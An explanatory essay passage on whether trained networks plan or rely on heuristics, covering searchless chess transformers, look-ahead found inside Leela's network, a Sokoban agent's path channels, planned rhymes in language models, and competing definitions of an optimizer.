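Some people think that these findings describe neural networks in general. The 2024 heuristics hypothesis holds that it is useful to treat all computation in a network as a combination of interpretable heuristics learned from the training data. On this view, each layer contains many heuristics, later layers build on the results of earlier ones, and networks handle new situations by combining heuristics in ways that never occurred in training. A stronger version, which the hypothesis's proponent is less sure of, adds that learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them is enough to reach human-level AI and beyond.

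The hypothesis's proponent concedes that language models may search or plan, and claims only that heuristics would carry out the process. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues report in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that a chess network represents its own future moves, which would be compatible with the hypothesis. The hypothesis is therefore much weaker than the claim that a network is a bag of heuristics with no algorithm to organise them.

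The bag-of-heuristics hypothesis may be too weak to test, since a large enough collection of simple functions can reproduce any computation. Its proponent acknowledges this and makes a narrower prediction that people will be able to understand the individual heuristics. Between a thousand and a million of them should be enough to reconstruct what a network does in a single forward pass. The 3,200 neurons per arithmetic operation in Llama3-8B fall within that range, and most of them have a recognisable pattern. But arithmetic and board games have simple rules, which makes it easy to guess what to look for. Researchers will also find simple heuristics more readily than complicated structures, even in a network that contains both.

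## Strong chess without a search tree

Ginsberg used chess to argue that correct actions may not follow a compact pattern, since moving one piece by a square can change the best move. Chess programs usually handle this by searching. Stockfish, which most experts consider the strongest, explores many possible move sequences and evaluates the resulting positions. Several groups have trained networks on the results of such searches and then had them play without a search tree. Their games show how well a compact policy can do at a task that seems to require search.

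### Direct and amortized optimization

To amortize a cost is to spread it over many uses. The term came into machine learning from statistics, and Beren Millidge's *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies it to optimization in general. A direct optimizer works out a solution to each problem as it arises, as a chess program does when it builds a new tree of moves on every turn. An amortized optimizer starts from a collection of problems with known solutions and learns a function that goes straight from problem to solution. For chess, the difference looks like this:

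```
direct:      best(s) = argmax over moves a of Q(s, a)
amortized:   w* = argmin over weights w of the average error of f(s, w) against best(s)
             then play f(s, w*)
```

Here s is a position, Q(s, a) is the value a search gives to move a, and f is the function computed by a network with weights w. A direct optimizer solves the first line again for every position, while an amortized optimizer solves the second line once, over a stored set of positions, and from then on only evaluates f.

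With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the best move regardless of what anyone has played before, while an amortized optimizer only fits its training data as well as possible, including any mistakes in it. Millidge adds that a tree-search program needs only the rules of chess and a lot of computation, whereas an amortized player would have to see millions of games. One reader objected that extra computation could produce more data, which is roughly how DeepMind's AlphaZero learns. It plays against itself, searches before each move and trains its network on the results.

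AlphaZero also searches when it plays, so it is a hybrid, like most strong game-playing systems. Amortized training does not rule out search inside the finished network. Millidge accepted that running a search inside the network might be the best way to reproduce a search's results, but thought the fixed length of a forward pass made this difficult.

### Training on Stockfish's evaluations

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of Stockfish's search a transformer could absorb. They built a dataset called ChessBench and trained on it as follows:

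1. Download 10 million games from the chess website Lichess, extract every position and discard duplicates. This leaves about 530 million positions.
2. Run Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This gives 15.3 billion values, or about 29 per position.
3. Convert Stockfish's scores, which are in hundredths of a pawn, to win percentages with the formula 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × score)). An advantage of one pawn becomes 59 per cent and an advantage of three pawns becomes 75 per cent.
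4. Divide the range from 0 to 100 per cent into 128 equal bins, and train a transformer to predict the right bin from a position and a move.

The network scores each legal move, and the program plays the one with the highest expected win percentage. The largest network has 270 million parameters in 16 layers.

Labelling the data took the equivalent of 8,864 days for a single copy of Stockfish. The trained network chooses a move in 57 milliseconds, while Stockfish takes about 1.5 seconds to evaluate every legal move as it did for the labels. At those speeds, the network must choose about 520 million moves, or 13 million games at 40 moves each, to save as much time as the labelling took. This excludes training time, and the network's moves are also not as good as Stockfish's.

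Ruoss and colleagues measured playing strength with Elo ratings, in which only differences matter. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 per cent, and one rated 400 points above about 91 per cent. The researchers also used 10,000 Lichess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move matched the solution.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved (per cent) |
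|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9 |
| Transformer, 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5 |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 s per position | 2935 | 100.0 |

In fast "blitz" games on Lichess, the largest network reached a rating of 2895 against humans. It remained 412 points behind the version of Stockfish that had labelled its data, a gap that corresponds to an expected score of about 9 per cent. Giving Stockfish ten times as long to label each move did not help the 9-million-parameter network, whose puzzle accuracy went from 84.0 to 83.3 per cent. The limit was therefore probably in the network or its training rather than in the quality of the labels.

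### Why memorisation cannot explain the results

Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions appear in the training data, so a network relying on memorisation alone would solve about one puzzle in a hundred. The overlap is 14.7 per cent for positions from ordinary games, mostly because there are few ways to begin a game and players favour the same openings, but every new game soon reaches positions absent from the data.

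The network is also too small to store its training data. Each label is one of 128 bins, which takes seven bits, so 15.3 billion labels take about 13 gigabytes. The network's 270 million weights take about one gigabyte at four bytes each. Some of the labels would compress well because many moves are bad, but the positions would need space too.

Networks memorise when data are scarce. Those with 7 million or more parameters began to overfit when trained on only 10,000 games, but not when trained on 100,000. Variety also matters. When Ruoss and colleagues let common positions recur as often as they do in real games, a small network solved 50 per cent of the puzzles instead of 83.

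The regularities these networks learn are partly specific to ordinary chess. Fischer random chess, or Chess960, shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. The 9-million-parameter network was rated 2054 against bots in standard chess, but only 1539 in this variant.

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to output a move directly, using ChessBench with positions containing unusual sets of pieces, such as three white queens, removed. On puzzles with such pieces, it chose Stockfish's top move 67.7 per cent of the time, compared with 70.5 per cent on ordinary puzzles. In Chess960, more than 99 per cent of its moves were legal, but it finished fifth in a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, down from third in standard chess.

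The network came last in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. A programmer can adapt a search program to Horde by changing the rules and the winning condition. The network had learned from values that assume ordinary chess, so adapting it would take new labels and more training. It still won 76 of its 250 games as Black, probably because capturing pieces is usually a good idea in both games.

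### How searchless the players are

Ruoss and colleagues trained three versions of the policy. The behavioural cloning version predicts Stockfish's best move from the position. The action-value version, which reached 2895, scores each legal move. The state-value version scores the position after each legal move and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off.

| Version | Network evaluations per turn | Relative Elo, same games | Relative Elo, same number of labels |
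|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Action-value | one per legal move | 492 | 252 |
| State-value | one per legal move | 257 | 264 |

In this literature, "searchless" means without a search tree. Only behavioural cloning is reactive in the strict sense. The two value-based versions choose among about 30 scored moves, which meets the working definition of search. But each candidate is a single action, as with the one-step checks in general policies, and the program never builds a sequence that includes the opponent's reply. The state-value version also needs a separate program that knows the rules to produce the position after each move. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe choosing moves by their resulting value as "emulating a search of depth 1".

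The value-based versions may be stronger because of their training labels rather than because they compare moves. With one million games, the action-value network had 1.6 billion labels and the other two had about 55 million each. When all three had 40 million labels, the two value-based versions were about equal, but behavioural cloning was still about 250 points behind. Ruoss and colleagues attribute this to its labels, which record the best move but not how good the alternatives were. They suspect that training on a full distribution over moves would close most of the gap. Later results support this, since networks trained that way are only about 40 to 90 points weaker when they choose a move directly than when they compare moves.

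The program that played on Lichess also used Stockfish. The training labels gave every forced checkmate a score of 100 per cent, however long it took, so the network was not trained to prefer a mate in three to a mate in five. It could switch between winning plans on successive turns and never finish the game. If the network's top five moves all scored above 99 per cent, the program checked them with Stockfish and played Stockfish's choice. Another small patch helped the program avoid draws by repetition, which the network could not detect because its input did not include earlier positions.

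### Humans, bots and the word "grandmaster"

The network that reached 2895 against humans reached only 2299 against bots. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Humans often resign lost positions, whereas bots play on and give the network more chances to spoil a win. Few people on Lichess play bots, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. Bots may be better at punishing tactical mistakes. Chess masters who reviewed the games found that, in most of the losses to bots, a single tactical blunder could explain the result. They described the network's style as aggressive, with frequent sacrifices that set human opponents difficult problems but were not always sound.

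Even a shallow search often catches tactical blunders, so the lower figure seems more informative about what the network lacks. Ruoss and colleagues call the play against humans grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" and refer to human master strength. They note that online blitz ratings are well above over-the-board ratings, and that nobody has tested these networks at slow time controls, where humans have time to calculate.

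### What search adds to the same network

AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project based on it, make it possible to compare a network with and without search. Their networks have two outputs: a policy, which gives each move a probability, and a value, which predicts the result of the game. Both programs use Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. The program then uses that value to update its estimate for every move on the path. At each step down, it takes the move with the highest total of:

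```
Q + c × P × sqrt(N) / (1 + n)
```

Q is the average value found so far after that move, P is the policy's probability for it, n is the number of earlier visits to the move, N is the number of visits to the position and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1.5 and the position has had 100 visits. A move with P = 0.6, 80 visits and an average value of 0.1 gets 0.21. A move with P = 0.1, five visits and an average value of 0.3 gets 0.55, so the next simulation tries it even though its policy probability is much lower. After the simulations, the program plays the move with the most visits.

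Ruoss and colleagues included both programs in their tournament:

| Tournament Elo | Policy alone | Value, one move ahead | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

With 400 simulations, Leela is 566 Elo points stronger than its policy alone and should score about 96 per cent against it. For AlphaZero the difference is 693 points. Part of each gain comes from comparing the values of single moves, but the tree adds more than 400 points beyond that in both programs.

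Ruoss and colleagues warn that comparisons between engines come with many caveats. AlphaZero and Leela learned from self-play rather than from Stockfish's labels, and they can see the history of the game. These differences matter less when comparing the same network with and without search. Even then, AlphaZero's and Leela's networks learned to guide a search, so their policies may not be as strong on their own as they could be.

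Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, measured one small network, with 6.3 million parameters, over a much wider range:

| Simulations per move | Elo |
|---|---|
| None (policy alone) | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

These ratings are on a different scale from those of Ruoss and colleagues. The first 100 simulations provide half the total gain, and each tenfold increase after that adds less than the one before.

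The policy's strength without search also comes from earlier searches. Braun's system ran an estimated 100 billion simulations during two and a half days of training. If the policy favours a move that wins a pawn and the search then finds a dangerous reply, more simulations go to safer moves, and the network learns from the new distribution of visits. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that Leela's policy learns in the same way, by matching the share of visits that each move received. All these networks therefore depend on search for their training, so amortization moves the computation to an earlier stage instead of removing it.

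### Chessformer

Later networks are stronger and use much less computation per move. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Ruoss and colleagues had fed in the position as a line of text, which obscures that opposite corners share a diagonal. Chessformer uses the whole position to calculate how strongly each square should attend to every other, so a rook's square can draw information from squares a rook's move away. The largest version built for playing strength has 191 million parameters and was trained on games in which Leela searched 600 positions before each move.

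| Player | Elo | Puzzles (per cent) | Billions of operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 94.2 | 427 |
| Chessformer, policy | 2374 | 93.5 | 7.6 |
| Chessformer, value one move ahead | 2466 | 97.2 | 152 |

The policy row is the clearest evidence that a reactive policy can play strong chess. The network chooses a move in a single forward pass, without scoring each move separately, and has a higher Elo than the earlier action-value network while using about one fifty-sixth of the computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that the same network won all five games against a human rated over 2100.

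A better policy also makes search stronger. When Monroe and colleagues put Chessformer into the full Leela program, it gained between 105 and 112 points over a version with an older convolutional network. Leela programs with Chessformer networks went on to win three events of the Top Chess Engine Championship, beating Stockfish in the final of one of them. Without search, Chessformer's policy was 278 points ahead of the older network's, so search appears to make up for part of a weak network's disadvantage. (Strong engines also draw more games, which narrows the differences between them.)

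Programs with search remain far ahead. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444 on a standard list for chess engines, although those ratings are not directly comparable with Chessformer's 2374.

### Training a network to play without search

Miłosz and colleagues tested whether networks like Chessformer fall short because they learn to imitate a search instead of to play without one. The number of visits a move received in the search is only a rough guide to how good it is for a player that will not search. The training positions are also unrepresentative, because a player without search makes different mistakes and ends up in different positions. To correct both problems, they trained Chessformer further on games against itself, without search, and rewarded good results. They also penalized it for abandoning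 moves that the original network had rated highly.

After 2,000 training steps, the rating had risen by 12 to 17 points, depending on the settings, and puzzle accuracy from 93.9 to just under 95 per cent. These gains are small compared with the hundreds of points that search adds. A longer run might do better, but so far the training mismatch seems to explain little of the gap.

In a control experiment, Miłosz and colleagues trained the network directly on puzzle solutions. It then solved 96.8 per cent of new puzzles, more than any of the self-play versions, but its rating fell by 258 points. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor substitute for games when judging how close a network has come to search. Ruoss and colleagues' 270-million-parameter network solved 95.4 per cent of puzzles, compared with 95.6 per cent for AlphaZero with search, but its rating was 171 Elo points lower.

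Forced checkmates show more directly where a single forward pass runs out:

| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by the original network (per cent) | 99.9 | 98.8 | 92.6 | 77.2 | 58.0 |

The decline is only partly due to longer puzzles giving the network more chances to go wrong. After a correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If the resulting positions are about as hard as other mates in four, the network finds the first move of a mate in five about 75 per cent of the time (58.0 divided by 77.2), compared with 99 per cent for a mate in two. Solving more than half of the five-move mates is impressive for a network that makes one pass per move. It may do so partly by representing later moves internally, as Jenner and colleagues reported for a related network.

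The further training mostly corrected near misses. The original network had ranked the right move second in 71 per cent of the puzzle positions it got wrong, and the new versions corrected 29 per cent of these. They corrected none of the 390 positions where the original network had given the right move a probability below 5 per cent. Self-play without search rarely tries such moves, so the network gets little chance to learn that they work. A tree search would reach many of them, because the second term of its formula keeps growing while a move goes unvisited. With c at 1.5, a move with a probability of 4 per cent gets a bonus of 0.6 after 100 visits to other moves, which is often large enough for the search to try it.

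## Look-ahead found inside trained networks

A chess network that finds more than half of five-move checkmates in one pass could be recognising mating patterns or working through later moves within that pass. Its games would look the same either way, so several groups have examined the activations and weights of networks that play without external search.

To establish that a network looks ahead, researchers have to show that it represents future moves and uses that representation to choose its present action. A probe can show only that the representation exists. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, yet the task requires no planning. To establish search, researchers would also have to show that the network compares alternatives by score.

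### The third move in Leela's network

Jenner and colleagues studied Leela's policy network without its usual tree search. Their version is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. It scores a move using only the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. The researchers guessed that the network would also store future moves on the squares involved.

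They did not expect look-ahead in every position, so they chose positions where simple heuristics would probably fail:

1. Start with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that have a single winning move and a best line of at least three moves. A move here is one player's turn, so the third move is the solver's second.
2. Discard the puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network solves.
3. Discard the puzzles that the full network fails, since it may be representing some other line.

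This left 22,500 puzzles. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, although neither of the first two moves involves that square.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they looked for a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that greatly altered the full network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then replaced the full network's activations on the original board with those from the altered board, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of the right move.

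In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55, which would reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

Jenner and colleagues also found a late attention head, labelled L12H12, that they describe as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to the one the network has to choose now. An attention head has a 64-by-64 grid of weights that set how much information each square draws from every other. In L12H12, the weight that lets the first move's landing square draw on the third move's landing square was the largest of the 4,096 in 29.8 per cent of puzzles. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the right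 move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero together.

Other heads seem to help compute the consequences of a future move. The network has 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could carry information about what the rook would attack from there. The researchers blocked this information in puzzles whose best line continued beyond the third move. In 60 per cent of them, the log odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other types of piece had little effect.

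A probe trained on the network's activations identified the third move's landing square 92 per cent of the time by comparing each square's activations with those of the first move's landing square. A similar probe on a network with random weights was right 15 per cent of the time.

Together, these experiments are good evidence of look-ahead in difficult tactical positions. They provide little evidence about how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play, because the filtering kept only 2.5 per cent of the puzzles, mostly by removing easy ones. In 83 per cent of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the solver has sacrificed a piece there, and the effects were weaker in the rest. The experiments do not establish search, because they all followed the single best line, and Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether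 the network compares it with other lines.

### Longer lines and rival lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh move, the last in a mate in four, seems to be near this network's limit. Patching the move's landing square had a small effect, and a probe located that square only slightly better than a probe on a random network did.

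How the network looks ahead depends on which squares the moves in a line land on. Head L12H12 is most important when the opponent captures on the square where the solver has just moved and the solver then plays somewhere else. It responds to this pattern at moves one to three, three to five or five to seven, so it appears to apply one general rule at several depths. It also has more effect in lines that end in checkmate, while a neighbouring head has more effect in other lines. When the first three moves all land on different squares, no single head is much more important than the rest.

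Cruz also looked for evidence that the network considers more than one line. The test required puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent and predicted with confidence how each line would continue. The first and third moves of both lines also had to land on distinct squares. Only about 600 of four million Lichess puzzles met these and several other conditions.

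In these puzzles, patching the landing square of one first move consistently made the network more likely to play the other first move. This is partly automatic, because the probabilities of all moves add up to one, so weakening one move strengthens the rest. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line is more informative, and it often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. This suggests that the network represents both lines and that each future move supports the first move that leads to it.

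That is closer to search than anything Jenner and colleagues tested. But to compare lines by value, the network would have to estimate how good the position is at the end of each line, and a change in that estimate would have to change the choice. Cruz's experiments show two lines competing for probability but don't show what determines their strength. L12H12 also seems to work within each line separately, with no sign of passing information between them. Cruz says the evidence cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

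### Correct moves that later layers override

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines how look-ahead combines with the rest of the network. Its main tool is the logit lens, which shows what the network would play if it stopped after a given layer. The lens switches off the contributions of all later layers and feeds the result into the network's usual output stage.

In a tournament between the policies of different layers, the rating rose from 351 Elo before the first layer to 993 after layer 5, then only slightly, to 1,082, by layer 10. It reached 1,670 after the second-last layer and 2,268 after the last. The moves favoured by intermediate layers often follow recognisable chess heuristics. In one mate-in-two position, the early layers favoured captures, layer 9 favoured checks and layer 12 favoured a quiet rook move. Only the final output gave the winning knight sacrifice.

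In other puzzles, which the researchers call forgotten puzzles, an intermediate layer ranks the winning move first but the final output does not. Using Jenner and colleagues' filter, they collected 8,648 of these, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. In every forgotten puzzle, the network also had to give the solver's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the earlier moves had been played, so it could follow the winning line after someone else had started it.

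When the network made these mistakes, its look-ahead still supported the winning move but was too weak to decide the output. Patching the third move's landing square still had an unusually large effect, and a probe could locate that square up to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. Setting the key weight in L12H12 to zero again lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of cases.

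A preference for quiet moves over sacrifices seems to have outweighed the solution in many forgotten puzzles. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of these puzzles, and the network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3 per cent. To measure this preference, the researchers used handwritten scores from an old version of Stockfish for concepts such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they multiplied the probability of every legal move by the change that move would make to a score, then added up the results. The early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent, while the late layers increasingly favoured the safety of the player's own king.

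They then changed the activations in the second-last layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 more but failed 129 it had solved before.

The intervention may do more than recover solutions the network had already found, since it also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Making a network more aggressive should help with puzzles anyway, because so many of them depend on a sacrifice. Still, a preference for safe play seems to explain much of the forgetting, especially since 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles were still solved just before the last layer's MLP.

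These results are consistent with a network that adds up many contributions, as in the arithmetic and Othello studies, and look-ahead is one of those contributions. A heuristic such as "avoid exposing your king" can outweigh a correct calculation. The heuristic usually helps, since the layer that overrides these correct solutions also adds about 600 Elo points. Someone who found the look-ahead mechanism and assumed that it determined the output would predict the wrong move in thousands of puzzles.

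Forgotten puzzles are also evidence that the network does not make its final choice by comparing values. Leela's value output was run separately on the position after the correct move and the position after the move the network chose, and it rated the first higher in 97.0 per cent of these puzzles. A program that compared those two moves by value would therefore nearly always have preferred the correct one.

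The training objective did not favour the wrong moves either. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits on the solution. If these positions had occurred in training, the network's targets would have strongly favoured the right move. The full Leela program also finds the solutions with enough search, but it takes longer because the last layer gives the winning move a low probability.

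### A Sokoban network that draws its plan on a grid

Leela's network has to finish its calculation in one pass, but a recurrent network carries activations over from one move to the next, so it can build up a plan over time. Researchers have studied one such network, DRC, on Sokoban levels with four boxes in an eight-by-eight playing area. It learns by model-free reinforcement learning, or trial and error without a built-in model of what its actions do. Before each move, it runs through its three layers three times, and each run is called a tick.

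In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for saying that such a network plans. It must form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts.

For the first condition, they trained probes to predict whether the agent will step onto each square again, and from which direction, and whether it will push a box off that square, and in which direction. Each probe received only the 32 activations that one layer holds for the square, yet it did far better than a probe given the board itself. Across the grid, the predictions form arrows that usually connect each box to a target.

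The arrows change from tick to tick. Routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the arrows first follow an obvious but blocked route, then switch to a longer one. In others, two boxes exchange targets. Bush and colleagues treat these examples as evidence for the second condition, but call them only suggestive. They also held the agent still for its first five turns, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The arrows came to predict the agent's later actions more accurately, as one would expect if the network was still improving its plan.

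To test whether the plan affects behaviour, they built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to walk, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations on the short route, and its vector for an arrow to those at the start of the long route. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

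| Success rate (per cent) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| The same, with random changes | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Agent pushes the box the long way | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| The same, with random changes | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

When the researchers drew only the first arrow of the long route, the network filled in the rest. This is strong evidence that it represents future moves and uses them. To tell whether it compares routes by value, we would need to know what makes the arrows switch, which probes cannot show.

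### How routes grow, stop and retreat

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of a DRC network. Its hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. Many have a simple meaning. A high number in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. Taufeeque and colleagues identified 59 such path channels, including some that combine several directions. Some cover roughly the next ten moves and others later ones, which lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square at different times.

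They tested these labels by erasing what a channel had carried over from the previous turn, while letting the network recompute it from the current board. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent when done to all 59 path channels, by 41.3 per cent when done to a random 37 of them, and by 10.5 per cent when done to the 37 non-path channels. On a ten-by-ten grid, including the outer walls, the 96 channels hold 9,600 numbers. That is far more than a reactive policy's "little state", such as Blockhead's five markers, which amounted to about 50 bits.

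The network updates each square from the three-by-three block of squares around it, using the same weights everywhere. Such a set of weights is a kernel. Some kernels respond to boxes and targets by activating a nearby square in the path channels. Others extend each route by a square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target. In an idealised case, a box on square 1 has to reach a target on square 6, and the "box right" channel develops like this:

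```
square              1     2     3     4     5     6
                   box                          target
start               >                       >
one extension       >     >           >     >
two extensions      >     >     >     >     >
```

Separate kernels make a route turn by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the kernels that extend a route straight ahead, so a route normally turns only when it cannot continue straight. At walls and targets, the network adds negative numbers that stop the route from extending. The kernels thus contain part of a world model, since they encode where a push would move a box and which pushes are impossible.

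The same mechanism lets the network abandon a bad route. In one 20-by-20 level, the route growing backward from the target reached a fork and continued straight up, then turned and hit a wall. The negative number at the wall spread back along the route and weakened it as far as the fork. The other branch then grew until it met the route coming from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the numbers at the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated this intervention on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where a route had faded next to a negative square. It prevented the fading in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in the short-term ones, where negative numbers also have other functions.

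If a box has two possible routes, the channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. Both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one soon eliminated the other. After the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

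### What the Sokoban network scores

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the strength of a route's activation works as a score. Targets raise the score, obstacles lower it, and the network selects the higher-scoring route. The network therefore scores two or more candidate plans and chooses between them by score, which comes close to the working definition of search.

The score does not match the reward used in training, which subtracts 0.1 for every step. In one test, researchers placed two partly completed routes in the network's hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each with two squares left to fill in. The network chose the longer route because that route's activation was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one. It normally takes short routes because they connect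 first, not because it measures their length.

This is not a reason to deny that it searches, because the breadth-first program for the maze never measured length either and would make the same mistake if given a long path that was nearly finished.

On this basis, Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a kind of system that Hubinger and colleagues described before anyone had found an example. There is good evidence that the network plans the route of a single box, but weaker evidence that it plans the whole level, and much of the difficulty of Sokoban lies in choosing what order to move the boxes in. The researchers cannot yet explain how the network switches between boxes, or why moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan. Nobody has shown that the network compares two complete solutions to a level.

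This kind of training appears to produce the method consistently. Four more networks trained from different random starting points developed similar path channels and kernels. In the network whose training the researchers tracked, the mutual suppression between directions had emerged after 19 million of the two billion steps.

The network has a weakness on larger levels that an ordinary search program would not have. Taufeeque and colleagues tested it on zigzag corridors of increasing size, using a small probe to read its actions because the original output stage accepts only ten-by-ten grids. It solved corridors up to 15 by 15 and failed on anything larger. It also solved the 20-by-20 level with the fork but failed on versions with sides of 30 and 40. It failed because activation fades as a route gets longer, and in the largest level the plan could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. Training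 on small grids had only required the kernels to be strong enough for short routes.

Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 by 25 and the fork level up to 40 by 40. A larger multiplier can make the plan loop while activations elsewhere change chaotically. The success of such a simple correction is good evidence that the researchers have identified the mechanism. It also shows that a network can learn a procedure that would work at any size but carry it out reliably only near the sizes it trained on.

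### Planned rhymes in language models

Some language models prepare for a word well before they write it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. When the researchers injected the features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the line ended with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model therefore represented two candidate endings and used one to shape the line, but the study does not show that it compared the lines leading to each and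 chose the better one.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In the larger models, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the second line end with the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed, but they did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. These models mostly retrieve the rhyming sound near the end of the line instead of writing towards a chosen word. They prepare better for words that are closer. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model activates features for "accountant", which make it more likely to write "an" instead of "a".

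## Whether heuristics and search can be told apart

The researchers who analyzed the Sokoban network concluded that it searches, because it selects the more strongly activated of two competing routes. Someone with a stricter definition of search could accept all their measurements and still disagree. Writers on learned optimization use several definitions, which give different answers even for short programs whose workings nobody disputes.

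### Four cases and four definitions

A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than its setting and off when it is warmer.

Gauss–Jordan elimination solves a set of linear equations by adding and subtracting them until each has one unknown left. Suppose the task is to minimize (x + y − 5)² + (x − y − 1)², which is zero when x + y = 5 and x − y = 1. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves 2y = 4, so y is 2 and x is 3. The method finds the best of infinitely many pairs without trying any others.

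Five steps of gradient descent get close to the same answer. Starting from (0, 0) and moving by 0.1 times the slope at each step, they pass through (1.20, 0.80), (1.92, 1.28), (2.35, 1.57) and (2.61, 1.74) and end at (2.77, 1.84). The total falls from 26 to 0.16.

The last case is A*, a route-finding program. It keeps a list of partial paths, like breadth-first search, but always extends the one with the lowest total of steps taken and estimated steps remaining. Here, its estimates are exactly right.

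Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possibilities using an explicit objective. A thermostat's setting is arguably an explicit objective, but the thermostat does not search through alternatives. A* and gradient descent meet both conditions. Gauss–Jordan elimination is a doubtful case, because the equations describe the objective but the method computes the solution directly instead of searching for it.

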